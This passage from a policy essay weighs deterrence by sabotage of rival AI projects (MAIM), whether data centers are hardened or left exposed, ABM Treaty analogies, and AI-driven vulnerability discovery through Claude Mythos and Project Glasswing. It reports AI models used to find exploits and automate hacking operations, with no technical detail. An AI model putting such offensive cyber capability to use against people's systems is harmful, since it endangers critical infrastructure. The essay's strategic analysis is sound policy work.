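That seems to favor hardening, but hardening takes years, and a rival can anticipate it. Suppose the rival is 60 percent sure that the project is dangerous, and will know for certain in a year, while there is still time to stop it. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 − 40, or 8. Waiting, and attacking only if the project proves dangerous, is worth 0.6 × (80 − 40), or 24, so the rival waits. But if the hardening will be complete within the year, a later attack won't be worthwhile. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the rival does better to attack now.

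| | Attack now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 8 | 24 |
| Hardening complete within the year | 8 | 0 |

So an announced plan to harden can make a cautious rival attack early, but this depends on the numbers. A rival only 40 percent sure of the danger would be worse off attacking now, with or without the hardening. And if the project's owner could raise C to 90 by threatening retaliation, even the exposed data center would be safe at p = 0.8.

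Iran's nuclear program, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as an analogy for MAIM, gives some idea of how such deadlines work in practice. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and in 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the program was nearing a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli strike could no longer stop it. Israel did not attack that year. It attacked in June 2025, and the United States then bombed Fordow. The deadline put pressure on Israel, but not enough to make it attack at the time. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was far less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be.

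### How well the treaty fits

The ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, whereas a ban on hardening would protect the ability to attack first. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation makes this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. In this respect, a hardened data center is more like a defended missile silo, which the treaty allowed, than a defended city.

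Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is built on preemption rather than retaliation, and say that their case rests on the features of AI, with nuclear deterrence only a teaching parallel. The comparison with missile defense could still hold if a finished superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. Hardening the AI project would then protect a means of taking away the rival's deterrent, and city shields were alarming because they threatened that deterrent. But it seems doubtful that AI could overcome nuclear retaliation unless one country gains a lead of years.

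An AI project can also recover from an attack more easily than a city can recover from a nuclear one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it, since developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. In the policy exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. In the example above, if a successful attack causes a delay worth only 30 instead of 100, the threat fails even at p = 0.8. A delay could be worth much more if the two sides used it to negotiate.

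The treaty also limited both superpowers in roughly the same way, whereas a ban on hardening would constrain whoever leads in AI more than its rivals. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance at American dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), they describe an alternative plan to harden the data centers, conceal progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about what would trigger an attack. By the example's logic, this plan both lowers p and raises C. It is safest if the threat of retaliation is already credible when construction starts.

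### Whether the threat would deter

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, its source is clear and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch. The leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and a rival can't be sure that sabotage will work or that it won't lead to war. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

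Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these tests apply to retaliation, which MAIM doesn't need. A government that expects sabotage has a reason for restraint even if it could never prove who was responsible. A threat also doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear force to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how severe, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

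The reply deals well with attribution and is right that vague threats can deter. But the example about critical infrastructure also counts against MAIM. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation keeps rivals from attacking the American power grid, it may keep them from attacking American data centers too.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a different problem. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, the loss to a country is "essentially the same" whether it halts its AI program or a rival destroys it, because the program is gone either way. A government that expects sabotage might therefore keep racing and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even then, because the racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and early, limited attacks would show it that worse could follow. This answer concedes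 a good deal, because a threat that only slows a race has not deterred it. Deterrence would need either a punishment that goes beyond the AI project or a promise that the other side will stop too. The promise is safer, but each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

The RAND critics also doubted that either country could disable the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. They feared that mutual suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the suspicion comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their response is fair if governments already believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing believes this, and he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with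 no single moment when one side wins everything. If he is right, a doctrine of preventive attack could create much of the fear that MAIM is meant to manage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the MAIM dynamic is. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China would respond with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate how a chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

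### What a rival can see

Satellites can count large data centers, as they counted launchers under the ABM Treaty, but they can't show how the AI inside is progressing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to how advanced a country's AI is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than competing American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

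Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress would be dangerous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and trigger an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough, especially if it came quickly or the work was spread across many companies and sites. Better spying would help, but the access needed to monitor a project also helps in stealing its secrets, so each side has a reason to keep the other's spies out.

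Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that poor visibility would destabilize any race for superintelligence. They add that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also say states could agree to inspect data centers and verify the location of chips. Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed using the threat of sabotage to obtain such inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to detect the crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that limited attacks could begin before the lines are clear avoids this circularity but risks attacks on harmless projects.

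Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Both are easier to monitor than software, but limiting them would delay many of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

A ban on hardening data centers would be easier to verify than a ban on superintelligence, but only some kinds of hardening could be checked. Satellite images would show tunnels and new air defenses, but not stronger cybersecurity. Nor would they show whether a company spread its computing across ten sites to survive an attack or because no single site had enough electricity. Two countries could comply fully with a ban on bunkers while their projects became steadily harder to disable.

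### Rival states and thieves

*Superintelligence Strategy* also urges governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is harder to do if projects are left open to sabotage. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The locks, staff checks and network controls that stop a criminal from copying the weights also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to watch or disrupt the project.

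Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rival states can see into projects and carry out successful cyberattacks on them. That level, the fifth on a scale developed at RAND, is meant to withstand the most capable states. A company could stop lower on the scale and still keep out most criminals. The AI company Anthropic adopted roughly this kind of security standard in May 2025. It was aimed at criminal groups and most other attackers, but not at the most sophisticated state operations.

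But the gap between states and criminals may not last. Criminals can acquire tools that states developed, and AI can make unskilled attackers more capable. A rival government that steals the weights may also guard them badly. Security set just below the level of the best state hackers would need constant adjustment, and no company could be sure who could get past it.

Another approach is to guard the weights closely and leave the building exposed. Strict limits on how much data can leave a facility make the weights much harder to copy but do nothing to stop a missile. This separates theft from sabotage better than any other approach, but preventing theft also prevents many of the milder forms of sabotage, because intruders who can interfere with a training run often have much of the access they would need to steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very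 resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Inspections could replace some of the spying if inspectors could check how a data center uses its chips without seeing the model weights. MAIM would still need the threat of sabotage in case an inspector found a violation.

### Protection in 2025 and 2026

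Policy has mostly moved toward more protection. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work that could resist attacks by the most capable states. IFP's proposals on AI policy, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organization, have since recommended that federal agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson 2026) described a report that recommended Washington designate AI models and data centers as critical infrastructure. This designation could also bring data centers more clearly under the American threat to respond to severe attacks on critical infrastructure, which would raise C.

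War has given governments a more immediate reason to harden data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, but that most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace.

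These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centers are easy to hit. Amazon's backups support the critics' claim that a well-distributed system can survive losing a site, although restoring a cloud customer's data is much easier than replacing the chips for a large training run. The countries involved were already at war, so the attacks don't show that a state would strike a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime to stop its AI.

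The United Arab Emirates is redesigning a 5-gigawatt AI campus originally planned for a single site of ten square miles, according to a September 2026 Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase is expected to go ahead with added protection, while the rest will probably be spread over several sites. A Chinese account of the plans, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), lists drone and missile interceptors, underground facilities and blast-resistant concrete among the options, and says officials may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The San Francisco startup Impact Drones has announced interceptor drones for data centers and other civilian sites, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026).

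Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that making the American AI industry more resilient would help deter conflict. Mazarr would combine hardened and dispersed data centers with American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI projects. The pledges might reassure a rival during construction, but nothing would enforce them, and a government that feared a rival with superintelligence would have little reason to keep them.

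Any agreement to leave data centers vulnerable would have to deal with attackers who never signed it. The United States faced a similar problem in 1967, when it planned a thin missile shield against China. Interceptors that stop a few drones would do little against a large missile attack by a superpower, so a treaty could allow a limited number of them, as the ABM Treaty did with missile interceptors. Dispersing data centers or building them in deep tunnels is harder to permit, because it protects an AI project from a superpower as well as from a weaker state such as Iran.

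## Whether AI-assisted cyber defense and other protections threaten rivals

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that countries are safest when defense has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A country can then protect itself without frightening its neighbors. The argument for the ABM Treaty, however, is that missile interceptors are dangerous, even though they seem about as defensive as a weapon can be.

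Jervis argued that nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings, so that missiles useful only for retaliation count as defensive and a shield that protects cities counts as offensive. Ordinary fortifications can also have an offensive effect. Jervis cites a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936 that the countries of central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border. Although the forts could not be used to invade anyone, they would stop France from coming to those countries' aid.

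Whether a defense threatens a rival depends on what it protects and whether it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation. By this standard, a shield over cities is threatening, while a defense of missile silos is not. Cyber defense is harder to classify because it can protect anything from a hospital to a nuclear command system, and because AI that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

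### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

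Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The aim was to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners did not include OpenAI, which had reportedly fallen about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. OpenAI ran a similar program. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

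Patching civilian software doesn't make a country freer to attack a nuclear power, because even with perfectly secure hospitals and banks it would be as exposed to nuclear retaliation as before. Many of the patches also protect the rival, since Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same open-source software and can install a Linux fix as soon as its maintainers publish it. Applied strictly, the ABM argument would still count this patching as a city defense, because it protects civilians from a rival's attack. This application of the argument is a reconstruction, and Glasswing's Chinese critics make a different complaint.

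### What worries Beijing

The Chinese complaint is about who gets to use the model first. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an analysis by China-based staff of the consulting firm IDC, who write that Glasswing's members can find and repair flaws quickly while Chinese companies have to search for them on their own. Chinese infrastructure would stay exposed for longer.

This argument is partly overstated, because fixes to open-source software are public. It is more convincing for software made in China, which Glasswing's partners have little reason to scan, and for the period before a fix comes out. Nine days after the launch, the cyber policy researcher Naveen Krishnan wrote in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026) that fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had been patched. An American company therefore knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws, many of them in software that China also uses.

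For many of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which lets outsiders check later that the details it reveals are the ones it held at the time. The hash can't prove that nobody exploited the flaws in the meantime. Governments keep some flaws for their own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to report, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a Chinese pipeline that sends new discoveries to the state, which can report them or save them for attacks. A Chinese official who knows about that pipeline would naturally suspect that the United States has a similar one.

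The US government then made the head start look more exclusive. On June 2 Anthropic had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, but ten days later the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Two weeks later, the government let it supply some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The curbs were brief, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said their purpose was to keep infrastructure safe, according to Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). But when a government restricts a tool to its own companies, it gives others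 a reason to see that tool as a weapon.

In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials saw the American model Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk by speeding up the discovery of flaws and the development of malware. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no example of an attack. Neither complaint was that American networks were becoming too secure.

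China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported using AI to find about 1,000 previously unknown flaws, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. This looks like the action-reaction pattern that McNamara described, except that a Chinese tool for finding flaws can also lead to repairs in software that Americans use, while more Soviet missiles could only make Americans less safe.

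### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

How much a head start is worth depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy or cheap attack is compared with defense for a given technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to this balance when both sides invest more. In their cyber model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to be left with

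A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, where A and D can't exceed N. With few flaws found on either side, the attacker gains from extra effort by both, because the two rarely find the same ones. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has little left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a large enough army can cover the whole front, but they doubt that missile defense follows it.

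The model assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The last column of the table changes that assumption for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the advantage never shifts to them. By June 2026 Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Operators can't shut down a nuclear reactor for every software update, and IAPS cites a survey of organizations that run industrial control systems in which only 15 percent applied patches at least monthly.

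Attackers now exploit flaws sooner after disclosure. The average delay fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, according to figures that IAPS cites. Some of the drop may be an artifact, since a flaw disclosed in 2026 can appear in the data only if someone exploited it quickly. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used a Claude model that predates Mythos to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos could not complete a separate test that simulated industrial equipment.

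Defenders have some advantages that the table leaves out. Glasswing's partners use Mythos to write patches and to check new software before release, so fewer flaws reach the public. Attackers and defenders who use similar models may also tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help the defender. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and former Pentagon cyber official Michael Sulmeyer hope that a period of offensive advantage will be followed by much safer software. Both worry about old equipment that nobody maintains. The evidence so far fits the initial period of offensive advantage. Much safer software later seems plausible for phones and browsers, which update themselves, but much less so for power plants.

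### Nuclear command systems

To retaliate, a nuclear power's leaders have to detect the attack, decide what to do and get an order to the missiles. Much of this runs on computers, so hackers who disabled the computers or fed them false data could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. Such an attack would lower s in the formula sN − I, where s is the share of the force that can be fired back. Securing the command system raises s, as defending missile silos does.

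*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, explains that a government that no longer trusts its command system may fire first while it still can, so a rival should want this defense to work. The risk depends partly on how the network is built. A centralized network is quick and easy to control, but an enemy might disable it by knocking out one hub, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. A network with many small nodes and alternative routes is harder to disable, but it costs more and is less efficient. If conventional and nuclear forces share a network, an attack on the conventional side may look like the start of a nuclear strike. The article considers the most dangerous attacks to be those that make leaders doubt their own data.

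AI could help a government find weak points in its command system before an enemy does. Repairing them makes both sides safer, but the same AI could search a rival's system for flaws, which gives the rival something new to fear. The government also can't show the rival what it has repaired without revealing how the system works. Anthropic's published examples of AI finding flaws come from widely used civilian software, so how well such models would do against nuclear command systems is still uncertain.

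### A cyber shield behind a cyberattack

The closest cyber equivalent of the ABM problem is a state that fixes the flaws in its own networks while using AI to break into others. Chinese officials have argued that the offensive use of AI is a threat, but the claim that better defenses add to that threat is inferred from the missile case.

A country can answer a cyberattack in kind only if it has flaws it can still use in the attacker's networks. An interceptor stops one warhead, but a patch defeats every copy of an attack that relies on the flaw. Suppose a rival has found 50 of the 100 flaws in a network. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, 45 of them still work if the network's owner has fixed 10 flaws, but only 5 if it has fixed 90. An owner that has fixed 90 could shut down the rival's power grid and expect little damage to its own. The rival may not discover how few of its attacks still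 work until it tries to retaliate.

The argument is weaker for cyber defense than for missile defense, because a rival doesn't have to retaliate with a cyberattack. Its nuclear forces still work, and a severe enough cyberattack might provoke their use. A cyber shield might therefore encourage attacks too small for anyone to consider a nuclear response. To escape nuclear retaliation, the shield's owner would also have to disable the rival's nuclear command, and the danger would then come mainly from the ability to do that.

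Cyber retaliation may not deter much anyway. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews past crises, war games and survey experiments in which cyber operations did not make conflicts more violent, and cites research that finds them cumbersome tools for coercion. Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia had nothing like it, but cyberattacks have mattered much less than electronic warfare on the battlefield there.

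The head start is also short. In June, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Securing a whole country's networks would take years, so here too a rival would probably catch up before that work was finished. It could then use its own AI to look for new flaws and repair its own systems.

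### Access to each other's networks

Another possible objection to strong cyber defense is that relations between rivals may be more stable when each has hackers inside the other's networks. Krishnan describes the American doctrine of persistent engagement in roughly these terms, with American intrusions balancing those of other states. He fears that tools like Mythos will spread to criminals and amateurs, who have no part in that balance.

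If AI instead helped defenders close most of the flaws, governments would lose the balance because each would know less about the other's plans and have fewer ways to retaliate short of war. This argument is again a reconstruction, since Krishnan doesn't expect defenders to catch up soon. The ABM Treaty gives the argument some support, because both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites that let them watch each other.

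But a satellite can only observe, while a hacker inside a power company's network can often sabotage it as well as spy on it. A victim who finds the intrusion can't be sure which the hacker intended. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a state with Mythos would probably want to use it to gather intelligence or quietly prepare later operations. The same access can therefore reassure the government that has it and alarm the one that discovers it. Ending this access seems worthwhile for power grids, where spying reveals little about a rival's intentions. The case is weaker for AI projects, because governments have few other ways to observe them.

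### Why cyber defense is not like missile defense

Two countries that left their civilian networks open to each other would also leave them open to every ransomware gang. Criminals are harder to deter than governments, because they have no cities to threaten with retaliation and their victims may not know who they are. Attackers also exploit unpatched software every day, whereas a city without a missile shield is harmed only if someone fires a missile at it. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year.

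Neither government could easily keep such a bargain. The United States complied with the ABM Treaty by limiting its own weapons, but private companies own about 85 percent of its critical infrastructure, according to Krishnan, and Congress has failed for two decades to make them share information about cyber threats. The US government can't make these companies patch their systems, and it would also struggle to stop them from doing so.

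Software patches are much easier to share than missile interceptors. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan offered to share missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a company with customers in both countries can send it to all of them at once. But attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, so publishing it puts anyone who installs it late at greater risk.

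The treaty could limit interceptors without limiting missiles because they were separate machines. An AI model that finds a software flaw can help repair it or exploit it, so banning the model as an offensive tool would also take it away from defenders. Cyber defense therefore fails Jervis's second condition, that others can tell defense from offense. The difference depends on whether the finder reports the flaw or keeps it secret, and a rival can't easily see that.

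### Speeding up defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that people should speed up the development of technologies that make defense easier. He called this "d/acc", short for acceleration that is defensive, decentralized or democratic. His examples include secure software, better air filtration against pandemics and tools that help people judge what is true. He thinks free societies do better where attack is difficult, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. Decentralization answers part of the ABM objection, because a defense that everyone can use doesn't leave one country freer to attack than the others.

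Project Glasswing fits only half of this idea. It speeds up defense, but one company decides who gets Mythos, and for a time in 2026 one government could overrule that company. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have been more decentralized, but Buchanan thought it would clearly have helped attackers in the near term.

A partial improvement in defense might even make wars worse. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. If attack is very easy, strengthening defense could therefore make the world more dangerous before making it safer. This is a serious concern for weapons that states use to fight wars, but it has little bearing on ransomware, where making attacks harder helps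 even if many still succeed.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin acknowledged that faster defense might not be enough if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.
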